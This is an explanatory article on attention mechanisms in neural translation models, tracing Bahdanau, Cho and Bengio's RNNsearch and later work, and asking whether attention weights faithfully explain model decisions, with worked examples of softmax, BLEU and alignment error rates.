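# Attention weights in translation, image captioning and sentence embedding, and whether they explain what a model does

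## Background: recurrent networks, weighted averages and two meanings of a good explanation

An attention mechanism is a component of a neural network that gives each part of an input, such as a word in a sentence or a region of a photograph, a weight and passes the weighted average on to the rest of the network. The weights are non-negative and sum to one, and the network computes them anew for each input. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced the mechanism for translation. Other groups soon applied it to captioning images and classifying single sentences. The Transformer, the design behind current language models, consists largely of attention layers.

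Engineers adopted attention because it makes networks more accurate. People can also display the weights over the words or the picture, and many have read the result as an explanation of why the network gave its answer. Jain and Wallace (2019) disputed that reading in *Attention is not Explanation*, and the debate has continued since.

### How a recurrent network reads a sentence

Networks compute with numbers, so the first step replaces each word with a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length that the network learns during training (the word's "embedding"). A recurrent network then takes the words one at a time. It maintains another vector, the hidden state, and at each word it computes a new hidden state from the old one and the current word:

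hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the vector for word t, hₜ is the hidden state after that word, and f is a learned function that is the same at every step. For "the film was dull", the network computes four hidden states. The first depends only on "the", and the last depends on all four words, although "the" can affect the last state only through the information about it that remains after three updates.

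Simple versions of f carry information poorly over long sequences. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds a memory cell and learned gates that control how much of the memory to keep, overwrite and pass on at each word. A bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) runs one LSTM from left to right and another from right to left, and joins their vectors at each position. Its hidden state for "film" therefore contains some information from "was dull" as well as from "the". Much of the later dispute depends on this difference between a word and the hidden state at its position.

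In 2014 two groups built translation models out of a pair of recurrent networks. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, used theirs to score candidate phrases inside an older translation system. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, had theirs write whole translations. In both designs an encoder reads the source sentence, and its final hidden state serves as a summary, c, of everything it has read. A decoder then produces the translation word by word. In the version by Cho and colleagues each decoder state depends on the previous state, the word just written and the summary:

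sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, yₜ₋₁, c)

The summary is the same size however long the sentence is. In the model that Sutskever and colleagues trained, it was always 8,000 numbers. They found that translations improved markedly when the encoder read the source sentence backwards. They had no complete explanation for this, but suspected that reversing the sentence helped by bringing its first words closer to the first words of the translation.

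Bahdanau and colleagues regarded the fixed-length vector as a bottleneck, so they kept all the encoder's hidden states. For each word the decoder generates, it receives a new weighted average of these states, called the context vector.

### From scores to weights

The weights in that average start out as scores. A small part of the network, which learns along with everything else, gives each position a score that can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the scores e₁ to eₙ into weights by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total:

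αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / (exp(e₁) + … + exp(eₙ))

Take a classifier, a network that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and give it the three words "dull slow film". Suppose the scores are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, and the weights come out at about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The context vector is then 0.67 times the hidden state for "dull", plus 0.24 times the one for "slow", plus 0.09 times the one for "film". (The same function usually sits at the output end of a network as well, where it turns scores for the possible answers into probabilities.)

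The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so 12, 11 and 10 would give exactly the same weights. Larger gaps concentrate the weight on the highest-scoring word, so scores of 20, 10 and 0 put more than 0.9999 of it on "dull". No weight ever reaches zero, and the weights add up to one even when no word in the input is relevant to the answer. A weight therefore measures a word's share relative to the other words and cannot show whether any of them matters much.

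A weight is also different from a contribution. If the hidden states for "dull", "slow" and "film" were the single numbers 1, 1 and 10, the words would contribute 0.67, 0.24 and 0.90 to the weighted average. "Film" would contribute the most despite having the smallest weight, 0.09.

### What a reader may conclude from a map

People still take attention weights for an explanation, for understandable reasons. There is one number per word, the numbers add up like shares of responsibility, and they are part of the computation that produced the answer, unlike a commentary written afterwards. Readers also need no training to read an attention map, which shades each word or image region by its weight. Researchers' wording has encouraged this interpretation too. Bahdanau and colleagues wrote that a weight "reflects the importance" of a hidden state. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding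 Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, wrote that attention "provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". They said this holds at least for tasks like translation, where outputs line up with inputs, but Jain and Wallace left out that restriction when they quoted the sentence as the commonly held view.

Someone who sees "dull" shaded darkest may conclude that the model looked at "dull", that "dull" mattered to the verdict, or that the verdict would have been different without "dull". Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

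The claim that the model looked at "dull" is true almost by construction. However, as *Staying True to Your Word* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2020) explains for BiLSTMs, every hidden state has already taken in the whole sentence, so the weight belongs to the word in its context. Whether "dull" mattered depends on what the later layers did with the average, which the weights do not show. Finding out whether the verdict would have changed without the word requires removing it and running the model again. The answers to these two questions can differ. If "dull" and "slow" are each enough for a negative verdict, removing "dull" does not change the verdict, though it would be odd to say that the word played no part.

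### Faithful and plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two meanings of a good explanation. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. It can have either property without the other. A text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce a sensible-sounding reason for another model's decision, but nothing ties that reason to what that model computed. Conversely, if a classifier relies on commas, a map that highlights the commas is faithful but is unlikely to convince people.

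An explanation is dangerous when it is convincing but wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge believes is the model's actual reasoning.

On these definitions, asking people whether a map looks right can only measure plausibility. To tell by eye that a map was faithful, they would already have to know how the model worked, and then they would not need the map. Showing that people make better decisions with the explanations does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the nicer-looking maps accompany the correct answers, even though every map would misrepresent how the model works.

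The two meanings are easy to confuse, even in careful work. Tutek and Šnajder say that a faithful measure should represent the true reasoning behind a decision. But their precise definition calls attention faithful when most of it falls on words that a human reader would judge relevant, which is a test of plausibility by the definitions above.

Testing faithfulness requires an assumption about what a model's reasoning is, and Jacovi and Goldberg found three behind the existing tests. The first is that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently must be unfaithful. This is easy to doubt, since two students can get every sum right by different methods. The second is that a model reasons similarly when it gives similar answers to similar inputs, so some tests check whether explanations vary when the answer does not. The third, usually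 found in tests of maps that highlight parts of the input, is that some parts matter more than others and each contributes independently, so erasing the highlighted parts should change the answer.

Every explanation simplifies, so a determined search will find an input on which it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs, instead of whether it is faithful. They also insist that "inherently interpretable" components be tested like any others, and attention is their example.

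In August 2026 a team at Guide Labs, which builds language models with interpretability as a training goal, offered a definition that a researcher can check by experiment. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, treat an explanation as a list of scores and judge it against a stated set of interventions, such as replacing any one word with a blank, and a stated tolerance. They impose two conditions:

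- **Agreement.** The scores must predict the effect of each intervention to within the tolerance: |measured change − predicted change| ≤ ξ, where ξ is the tolerance.
- **Validity.** The model's training must have covered inputs altered in this way.

Suppose the scores imply that blanking out "dull" will lower the model's output by 1.5, and the measured drop is 1.4. With a tolerance of 0.2, the scores agree with the measured effect. But if the training data contained no blanks, the 1.4 may only reflect how the network extrapolates to unfamiliar input.

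This makes faithfulness a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg asked, but it also narrows the term's meaning, because scores that correctly predict the effects can pass without revealing anything about the steps in between. The conditions also suit the team's own model, which learned from text with words masked out. Attention weights can't be tested this way until someone specifies what change a weight should stand for, since a weight of 0.67 does not by itself predict a change of any particular size.

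### Gradients and leave-one-out removal

To check an attention map without relying on human opinion, researchers usually compare it with an importance measure, a score for how much each part of the input affects the output. Two such measures are common.

Leave-one-out removal is the more direct. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, define a word's importance as the model's confidence in its original answer minus its confidence in that same answer once the word is gone:

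importance of word i = p(answer | whole sentence) − p(answer | sentence without word i)

If removing "dull" lowers the model's confidence in its answer from 0.90 to 0.60, the importance of "dull" is 0.30. A negative value means that the model was more confident without the word. Scoring every word in a sentence of n words takes n extra runs of the model. In their 2016 work on erasure, Li and colleagues instead measured the change in confidence in the correct label, which is useful for finding words that cause errors. But to explain an answer that may be wrong, we need to measure the model's confidence in that answer.

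The gradient takes less computation. It is the rate at which the output changes when one input number changes by a tiny amount, and a single backward pass through the network, as used in training, computes it for every input number at once. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed it for each pixel of a photograph. A small change to a pixel with a large gradient changes the output a lot. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, applied the idea to text, where each word has one gradient for every number in its vector.

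Feng and colleagues combine these into one score per word by multiplying each number in the word's vector by its gradient and adding up the products. The score estimates how much the output would fall if the word were removed. Over short distances the network is roughly linear, so shrinking the word's vector to zero should lower the output by about this sum.

The gradient's estimate can be badly off, because removing a word is not a tiny change. Li and colleagues gave a simple recurrent network the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". The gradients emphasized only the second clause. Yet the network classified the whole sentence as very negative and confidently classified the second clause alone as positive, so the first clause must have made the result negative. In the terms of Madsen and colleagues, gradients do not guarantee agreement.

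Removing a word may leave a sentence unlike anything in the training data, and a network's confidence on such input can be meaningless. Feng and colleagues gave a question-answering model the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" and kept deleting the least important word as long as the answer stayed the same. When only the word "did" was left, the model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence had risen from 0.78 to 0.91. Leave-one-out scores are differences between such confidences. They also miss redundancy. If "dull" and "slow" are each enough for the verdict, both can score close to zero.

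So neither measure is ground truth, as Jain and Wallace, who compared attention weights with both, acknowledge. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, reports the stronger objection that such a comparison assumes one of the methods is nearly ideal. If attention weights and gradients rank the words of a sentence differently, at least one of them is not ranking the words by their effect on the answer, but the mismatch alone does not show which.

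## Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio: attention for translation

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio wanted to improve the translation models of 2014, which did badly on long sentences. They and a fourth colleague had measured this in *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation* (2014). The two models they tested compressed the source sentence into one fixed-length vector. Both did fairly well on short sentences but much worse on longer ones, and they also did worse when a sentence contained words missing from their vocabularies.

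Bahdanau was then an intern in Bengio's laboratory in Montreal. The AI newsletter Turing Post retells the account of the idea's origin that he made public in December 2024. He first planned to use two "cursors", one moving through the source sentence and one through the translation, but this was too complicated to finish during an internship. He then tried moving both cursors in step, which worked but struck him as inelegant. Finally he thought of letting the decoder learn where to put the cursor. He had in mind the translation exercises from his English lessons at school, in which he looked back and forth between the two texts. In a podcast interview, SuperDataScience's *Attention, World Models and the Future of AI, with Prof. Kyunghyun Cho*, Cho recalled that Bahdanau sketched the method on paper one morning and had it working within three or four days. Cho said the group needed a better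 algorithm because Sutskever's team at Google was running a similar model on eight graphics processors and Montreal was using one.

Bahdanau named the model RNNsearch. Bengio added the word "attention" in one of the last drafts, and it appears in only one passage of the paper. Bengio, too, was thinking of human translators, who concentrate on a word or a few words at a time. The comparison with a reader's gaze therefore dates from the mechanism's invention, which may be part of the reason people took the weights for a record of where a model "looks". In 2025, ten years after publishing the paper, ICLR made it runner-up for its Test of Time award, behind the paper on the training algorithm Adam (ICLR, 2025).

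### How the model produces one word

The encoder is bidirectional, and its forward and backward networks each produce 1,000 numbers at every word. (Their units are a simpler relative of the LSTM.) The hidden state for word j joins the two lists:

hⱼ = [forward stateⱼ ; backward stateⱼ]

Bahdanau and colleagues call these 2,000-number vectors "annotations". They expected each one to represent mainly the words around word j, because recurrent networks represent recent input best, but they did not measure this.

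The decoder has a state of its own, sᵢ₋₁, when it is about to produce word i of the translation. A small feedforward network, which the authors call the alignment model, compares this state with each hidden state of the encoder and returns a score:

eᵢⱼ = vᵀ tanh(W sᵢ₋₁ + U hⱼ)

The learned matrices W and U turn the two vectors into lists of 1,000 numbers each. The network adds the lists, and the function tanh squeezes each sum into the range from −1 to 1. The learned vector v then combines the 1,000 results into a single score. Researchers call this additive attention because it adds the two lists. The network needs a score for every pair of a source word and a target word, so translating 20 words into 20 words takes 400 scores. U hⱼ stays the same throughout the translation, so the network saves time by computing it only once per source word.

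The softmax turns the scores for word i into weights αᵢⱼ, and the context vector is the weighted average of the hidden states:

cᵢ = αᵢ₁h₁ + αᵢ₂h₂ + … + αᵢₙhₙ

Suppose the source sentence has three words, and shrink the hidden states to two numbers each: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If the scores are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the context vector is

0.665 × (1, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 1) + 0.090 × (1, 1) = (0.755, 0.335)

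At the next word, the encoder's three hidden states are the same, but the decoder's state is different, so the scores change, say to 0, 2 and 1. The weights become 0.090, 0.665 and 0.245, and the context vector becomes (0.335, 0.910).

The decoder then updates its state as in the model of Cho and colleagues, but with the new context vector in place of the fixed summary:

sᵢ = f(sᵢ₋₁, yᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

The function f computes a candidate state from these three inputs and mixes it with the old state, in proportions that a learned gate sets separately for each of the state's 1,000 numbers. A final layer, which also receives the context vector directly, gives a probability to every word in the French vocabulary. The program uses beam search, which tracks several promising partial translations at once and outputs the most probable complete one it finds.

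The equations also limit what a weight can mean. The score for word i uses sᵢ₋₁, a state the decoder computes before it takes in word i−1, so the weights for word i are the same whether the previous word was "zone" or "région". The network also computes the weights shown beside a French word in an attention map before it chooses that word.

Besides the context vector, the decoder gets information about the English sentence from its starting state, which is computed from the backward network's state at the first word. The backward network has read the entire sentence by that point, so the starting state gives the decoder a compressed summary that does not depend on the attention weights.

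### Training without marked alignments

The training data pair English sentences with French ones but do not mark which word translates which. Traditional translation systems treated this word alignment as a hidden variable and inferred it. RNNsearch computes its attention weights directly, and it learns to do so together with the rest of the network, by training to increase the probability it gives to the correct French words.

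This works because every step from score to prediction is smooth. Backpropagation, the backward pass used in training, calculates how a tiny change in each learned number would alter the error in the output. For the attention step the calculation is short. When the score eᵢⱼ rises slightly, the context vector changes at the rate

αᵢⱼ (hⱼ − cᵢ)

In the first step of the example, raising the first score moves the context vector in the direction 0.665 × ((1, 0) − (0.755, 0.335)), or about (0.163, −0.223). If moving in that direction would have made the correct French word more probable, training adjusts v, W and U to raise the score in similar situations. Training could not adjust the scores this way if the decoder took only the highest-scoring hidden state, because a tiny change in the scores almost never changes which one is highest. Bengio told Turing Post that this was why attention had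 to be "soft", a budget that the network can split across all the positions.

This kind of training favors any shift in attention weights that improves the prediction, whether or not the weight falls on the word a linguist would pick.

Bahdanau and colleagues also described the context vector as an expected value. If αᵢⱼ is the probability that target word i is a translation of source word j, then cᵢ is the average hidden state over all the possible alignments, each counted by its probability. The arithmetic is right, but the decoder goes on to make a single prediction from the average, which is different from making a prediction for each alignment and averaging those:

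prediction from (α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + α₃h₃) ≠ α₁ × prediction from h₁ + α₂ × prediction from h₂ + α₃ × prediction from h₃

Suppose a crude predictor outputs a particular French word only when both numbers it receives are above 0.3. Of the three hidden states in the example, only (1, 1) meets this condition, and its weight is 0.090, so averaging over alignments would give the word a probability of 0.09. But the context vector (0.755, 0.335) also meets the condition, so the predictor outputs the word with probability 1 when given that vector. For this sort of reason, *Latent Alignment and Variational Attention* (2018) uses the word "alignment" only for the probabilistic model and treats soft attention as one way of estimating it. Calling a weight a probability of alignment is an interpretation of the formula, and the network was not trained to make that interpretation true.

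### The English–French experiment

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio trained their models on English–French data from the 2014 round of WMT, a yearly translation competition. They selected 348 million words from a total of 850 million, drawn from parliamentary proceedings, United Nations documents, news commentary and web text. In each language, they kept the 30,000 most frequent words and replaced all others with a single "unknown word" marker. They compared RNNsearch with the encoder–decoder of Cho and colleagues, training each model once on sentences of up to 30 words and once on sentences of up to 50. The test set was 3,003 sentences from news articles.

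They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how far a translation overlaps with one written by a human. For runs of one, two, three and four words, BLEU takes the share of the runs in the machine's output that also occur in the human reference. It then multiplies the four shares and takes the fourth root:

BLEU = 100 × brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

The brevity penalty is 1 unless the output is shorter than the reference, and it prevents a system from scoring well by producing only high-confidence words. Suppose the reference is "the doctor may admit a patient today" and the machine writes "the doctor can admit a patient today". Six of its seven words match the reference, as do four of its six word pairs, two of its five triples and one of its four four-word sequences. The score is about 49 out of 100, even though the translation has little wrong with it. Researchers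 normally compute the shares over a whole test set, where such chance mismatches partly average out, and use the result to compare systems on the same text.

| System | All test sentences | Sentences without unknown words |
|---|---|---|
| No attention, trained on up to 30 words | 13.93 | 24.19 |
| RNNsearch, trained on up to 30 words | 21.50 | 31.44 |
| No attention, trained on up to 50 words | 17.82 | 26.71 |
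| RNNsearch, trained on up to 50 words | 26.75 | 34.16 |
| RNNsearch, up to 50 words, longer training | 28.45 | 36.15 |
| Moses | 33.30 | 35.63 |

Moses is a phrase-based system, the conventional kind at the time, which builds translations from many separately tuned components. It stayed almost five points ahead on the full test set. RNNsearch matched it only on sentences without unknown words, where the neural models were also barred from producing the unknown-word marker. The abstract describes RNNsearch's performance as "comparable" to the phrase-based system's without mentioning this condition, though the results section states it. Moses did have the advantage of training on an additional 418 million words of text in one language.

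The gain over the older neural model is large. RNNsearch trained on short sentences scored 21.50 BLEU, beating even the model without attention trained on longer sentences, which scored 17.82. RNNsearch also learned more from each pass through the data. The two models trained on sentences of up to 50 words took about the same time, 111 hours with attention and 108 without, but RNNsearch went through the data 2.2 times and the other model 4.5 times.

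However, part of the nine-point gain from 17.82 to 26.75 may come from RNNsearch's larger and better encoder rather than from attention. The older model's encoder read in one direction and had 1,000 units, while RNNsearch had a second encoder network that read backwards. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio did not test a two-way encoder without attention.

### Long sentences

Bahdanau and colleagues had predicted that attention would help most on long sentences, so they broke the scores down by sentence length. Without attention, BLEU scores fell steeply as sentences got longer. The RNNsearch model trained on sentences of up to 50 words showed no decline, even on sentences of 50 words or more.

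Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio gave two examples of errors made by the model without attention. One English sentence defines an admitting privilege as a doctor's right to admit a patient to a hospital, "based on his status as a health care worker". The model translated the first half correctly but ended with "en fonction de son état de santé", "based on his state of health". RNNsearch, which uses attention, kept the meaning to the end. In a sentence about Disney, the model without attention began to stray from the original meaning after about 30 words and then left out a closing quotation mark.

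*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) later qualified this result, reporting that attention had helped "somewhat" with long sentences. It compared a large English–Spanish neural system with attention to a phrase-based system on news sentences grouped by length. The neural system scored better overall, but the phrase-based one overtook it at 60 subword tokens (words or pieces of words). On sentences of 80 or more tokens, the neural system fell far behind because it stopped translating too early. Its output was 0.859 times the expected length, and BLEU's brevity penalty alone lowers the score by about 15 percent for that.

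### The four alignment pictures

The paper's evidence about what the weights mean is a figure with four grids. Each grid has the English words along one side and the French words that RNNsearch produced along the other. The shade of each square shows the weight of one English position for one French word, from black for 0 to white for 1. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio describe the first sentence as arbitrary, and they drew the other three at random from the test sentences with 10 to 20 words and no unknown words.

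Most of the bright squares lie along the diagonal, since English and French word order is largely the same. They leave it where the order differs, as when RNNsearch translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne". In the row for "zone", the weight skips over two words to "Area", and in the next two rows it moves back one word at a time, to "Economic" and then to "European".

An earlier model could not have made this jump. In *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013), Alex Graves had trained a network to produce handwriting for a given text. The average letter took more than 25 pen positions, and the network had to learn which letter it was writing at each moment. Graves gave it a "soft window", a weighted sum over the letters, in which bell-shaped curves determine the weights:

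weight of letter u at time t = Σₖ aₖ exp(−bₖ (mₖ − u)²)

The network sets the height a, the narrowness b and the center m of each of ten curves. It can move the centers only forward, which suits handwriting, and the weights need not sum to one. Graves published a picture of the weights and wrote that one could loosely interpret them as the network's "belief" about which letter it was writing. Bahdanau and colleagues considered the one-way movement a severe limitation for translation, where word order often changes. Removing it required computing a score for every pair of words, which they considered acceptable for sentences of 15 to 40 words but thought might be an obstacle in other tasks.

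Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio used another of their pictures to argue for soft alignment. It shows "the man" translated as "l' homme". French has several words for "the", and the right one depends on the noun, so a translator has to know which word follows "the". A hard alignment, which links each French word to a single English one, would pair "l'" with "the" and "homme" with "man", so the noun could not help in choosing the article. In the picture, the row for "l'" has weight on both "the" and "man".

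The argument is weakened because each hidden state in RNNsearch can carry information about more than its own word. The backward network processes "man" before "the", so the hidden state for "the" can encode that a masculine singular noun follows. A decoder that used this state alone might also have produced "l'". Testing this would require forcing all the weight onto "the" and checking whether the article changed, and the paper reports no such test.

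Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio write in the abstract that the alignments "agree well with our intuition", and in the introduction they call them linguistically plausible. Four readable pictures can support that much, at least for short sentences made of common words. Three of the sentences were drawn at random, which gives some protection against picking flattering cases, but the pool left out the long sentences the mechanism was designed for. In the conclusion they go further and state that the model can correctly align each target word with the relevant source words, "or their annotations". They also write that the figure shows which source positions "were considered more important when generating the target word". In the terms Jacovi and Goldberg used six years later, that is a claim about faithfulness, and the evidence given for it was that the alignments in the pictures looked right.

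Researchers in the laboratory also found the pictures persuasive. Cho remembers a web page, built by the intern Bart van Merriënboer, that translated whatever a visitor typed and showed the attention weights between the words. He called it beautiful and said that such demonstrations give people more intuition about how an algorithm works.

### Other ways of computing the scores

Luong, Pham and Manning (2015), in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, tried simpler designs on English and German. (Their paper won a test-of-time award of its own from ACL (2025), the Association for Computational Linguistics.) They compared the encoder's hidden states with the decoder's current state sᵢ instead of the previous one, and tested several ways of scoring:

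- **Dot:** sᵢᵀhⱼ, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products.
- **General:** sᵢᵀWhⱼ, the same with a learned matrix in between.
- **Concat:** vᵀ tanh(W[sᵢ ; hⱼ]), which is the additive score in another notation.
- **Location:** W sᵢ, which gives one score per position from the decoder's state alone and ignores what the source words are.

With the decoder state (2, 1) and the hidden states (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the dot scores are 2, 1 and 3, and the weights are 0.245, 0.090 and 0.665. The dot score has no learned parameters of its own and takes little computation, and the Transformer uses a rescaled version of it. Textbooks now use the same terms for all these designs. In Dive into Deep Learning's *The Bahdanau Attention Mechanism*, the decoder's state is the "query", and each hidden state of the encoder is both a "key", which is scored against the query,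 and a "value", which goes into the average.

Luong and colleagues added one component at a time, so their results isolate the effect of attention better than the Montreal comparison does. Their English–German system scored 14.0 BLEU without attention and 16.8 with location attention, which sets the weights without using the content of the source sentence. When they also fed each step's attention output into the next step, the location version reached 18.1. The dot and general versions, whose weights depend on the source content, reached 18.6 and 17.3. Since the location version translated about as well as the other two, an improvement in BLEU is weak evidence that the weights pick out the right words.

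The scoring types did differ in how much they helped the system handle unknown words. It could replace each unknown-word marker in its output with the help of the source word that the weights pointed to, which is useful only if that is the right word. This gained 1.9 points with dot scores, 1.8 with general and 1.2 with location. Luong and colleagues concluded that the location type does not learn good alignments.

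The additive score did poorly in their tests, but they suspected that this was because they had simplified it by fixing part of its matrix. *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (2017) found the additive score slightly but consistently better than the multiplicative kind, and the size of the scoring network hardly mattered. The authors were more surprised that models without attention did very badly, even though their decoders received information from the encoder at every step. The models with attention made much larger updates to the decoder's states during training, and the authors wondered whether attention might be "purely a vehicle for easier optimization", helping the training signal get through. Cho similarly describes the difficulty before attention as underfitting, or failing to learn what was in the data, and blames training signals that faded on their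 way back through long sequences. If easier training accounts for much of the gain, the success of attention is even less of an argument for reading the weights as reasons.

Luong and colleagues also limited how much of the sentence the decoder averages over. Their "global" attention covers every source word, as in RNNsearch, while their "local" attention covers only a window of ten words on either side of a chosen position. In one version of local attention, the window moves forward one word at a time, much like the pair of cursors that Bahdanau had moved in step. In the other, the network predicts the center of the window, and a bell curve reduces the weights toward the edges. The curve multiplies a weight by 0.61 at five words from the center and by 0.14 at ten. The formula does not rescale the weights afterward, so they add up to less than one. The version with predicted centers gave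 the best single model, at 19.0 BLEU, or 20.9 after replacing unknown words.

The maps from local attention are much sharper than those from global attention, as expected, since the design forces most of the weights to zero. The maps from global attention are blurrier than the ones Bahdanau and colleagues published. Luong and colleagues thought this might be because German is harder to translate into than French. The sharpness of a map can therefore depend on the model's design or the language pair. Researchers also have to decide which word each row of the map belongs to. Luong and colleagues assigned each set of weights to the word the decoder had just taken in when they used dot, general or concat scores, and to the word it was about to produce when they used location scores.

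They also noted that Bahdanau and colleagues had shown alignments for a few sample sentences, and that nobody had yet assessed the learned alignments as a whole. They began to do so by comparing their own models' weights with reference alignments for 508 sentence pairs.

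## Do translation attention weights match word alignments?

Luong and colleagues could assess whole sets of weights because people had already aligned some sentences by hand. RWTH Aachen University distributes 508 English–German sentence pairs from the European Parliament in which annotators linked the words that translate each other. They marked clear links as "sure" and doubtful ones as "possible". *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (Ghader and Monz, 2017) reports 10,534 links in the set, 91 percent of them sure.

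The annotators worked only from the sentences, so agreement with them shows that attention weights match the judgement of bilingual readers. Measuring this agreement therefore tests plausibility in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

### Alignment error rate

To compare attention weights with human alignments, Luong and colleagues kept only the source word with the largest weight for each word of the translation, because annotators mark links as present or absent rather than weighting them. The network's own translation has no human-marked links, so they used forced decoding. At every step they fed in the next word of the human translation, regardless of the network's own prediction, and recorded the weights.

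The usual score is the alignment error rate, which Li (2022), in *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning*, gives as

AER = 1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|)

Here A is the set of links taken from the network, S is the set of sure links, and P is the set of all sure and possible links. The bars denote the number of links in a set, and ∩ denotes the links that two sets share. A lower score is better.

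The German sentence "der Mann hat geschlafen" can be translated as "the man slept". Annotators might mark three sure links, the–der, man–Mann and slept–geschlafen, and one possible link, slept–hat. If the largest weights give the–der, man–Mann and slept–hat, two of the three links are in S (the sure links) and all three are in P (the sure and possible links), so the error rate is 1 − (2 + 3)/(3 + 3), or 0.17. If the largest weight for "slept" falls on "Mann" instead, the rate is 1 − (2 + 2)/(3 + 3), or 0.33.

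Taking only one source word per target word limits how many links the network can find. If the annotators had also marked slept–hat as sure, the network could have found at most three of the four sure links, and its error rate would have been at least 0.14.

Luong and colleagues measured alignment error rates of 0.39 for global attention and 0.34 for their best local model. They called these results comparable to the 0.32 scored by the Berkeley Aligner, a conventional statistical program. That baseline now looks weak, since Li's tutorial lists 0.205 for the Berkeley Aligner on the German–English test set and 0.187 for GIZA++, another statistical aligner. Both programs learn from translated text without word links marked by people, so their scores depend partly on how much text they are trained on.

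The 0.39 also comes from the location version of global attention, whose scoring formula ignores the content of the source words. The best local model moves its window forward one word at a time. English and German often have similar word order, so a network can apparently get many links right from position alone.

Lower alignment error also did not correspond to better translation. The local model with predicted centers translated better than the one with the advancing window, but its alignment error was higher, at 0.36 compared with 0.34. An ensemble of models translated far better than either, but its alignment error was also 0.34.

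### Attention one word off

In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles avoided forced decoding by aligning the source sentences with the networks' own translations. These translations had no human word alignments, so they used a statistical program, fast-align, to link the words. The match score is the share of output words for which the linked source word has the largest attention weight. The probability mass is the average total attention weight on the linked source words. If fast-align links the output word "slept" to "geschlafen", and the weights are 0.6 on "geschlafen" and 0.4 on "hat", then "slept" counts as a match and contributes 0.6 to the average.

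| Other language | Match, into English | Match, out of English | Mass, into English | Mass, out of English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 72.5% | 73.4% | 65.0% | 64.1% |
| Czech | 78.0% | 76.1% | 63.3% | 59.7% |
| German | 14.9% | 77.2% | 16.0% | 63.2% |

The attention weights of five of the six models agree fairly well with the word alignments from fast-align, which also makes mistakes. In the German–English example that Koehn and Knowles printed, all the weights seem to be one position away from the right word, yet the model translated well. Koehn and Knowles had also seen divergences this large with other training data.

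They knew of no "intuitive explanation" for the shift. They noted more generally that every hidden state carries information about the whole sentence. A decoder might therefore be able to translate a word from its neighbor's state, but they did not test whether this model did so.

A mistake in matching weights to output words could also produce a shift, but that seems unlikely here because the other five models came from the same group and went through the same procedure. The language pair is not the cause either, because Ghader and Monz trained their own German–English models, and in the better one 54 percent of the weight fell on the words that human annotators had linked.

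The German–English map correctly shows which hidden states entered the average, but its brightest square does not reliably mark the word being translated.

### Nouns, verbs and the rest

Attention weight on words other than the linked word may be an error, or it may help the translation. Koehn and Knowles suggested that a network translating a verb may need the verb's subject and object to settle its meaning. Ghader and Monz examined this by grouping the words of the English translations by part of speech.

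Two models trained on 4.2 million sentence pairs both used dot scores, but only one fed each step's attention output into the next step. This input-feeding model had a lower alignment error rate, 0.37 against 0.60, and also translated better, with 27.2 BLEU against 23.9 on the hand-aligned sentences. These totals alone do not show that better alignment causes better translation.

The parts of speech complicate that conclusion. In the input-feeding model, the share of weight on the linked source words was:

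| Word being generated | Weight on linked words |
|---|---|
| Numbers | 73% |
| Nouns | 68% |
| Adjectives | 66% |
| Adverbs | 50% |
| Verbs | 49% |
| Prepositions and postpositions | 47% |
| Pronouns | 45% |
| Particles | 36% |

Verbs have only slightly more human links than nouns, 1.2 per word against 1.1, so extra links do not explain the gap. For each word, Ghader and Monz also computed two losses. The attention loss measures how far the weights depart from the human links:

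attention loss = −Σⱼ (human share of source word j) × log(attention weight of source word j)

If a word has two links, each has a human share of one half. The prediction loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct word. On average, verbs had almost twice the attention loss of nouns but a lower prediction loss. The two losses rose and fell together more closely for nouns than for verbs.

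So departing from the alignment does not generally hurt the prediction of verbs. Ghader and Monz go further and conclude that attention to other words is necessary for translating verbs, but their correlations cannot establish that. The researchers did not force the weights back onto the words linked by the alignment to see whether the verbs got worse. Nouns may be harder to predict simply because there are so many of them, including names and rare terms, which also weakens the comparison of averages.

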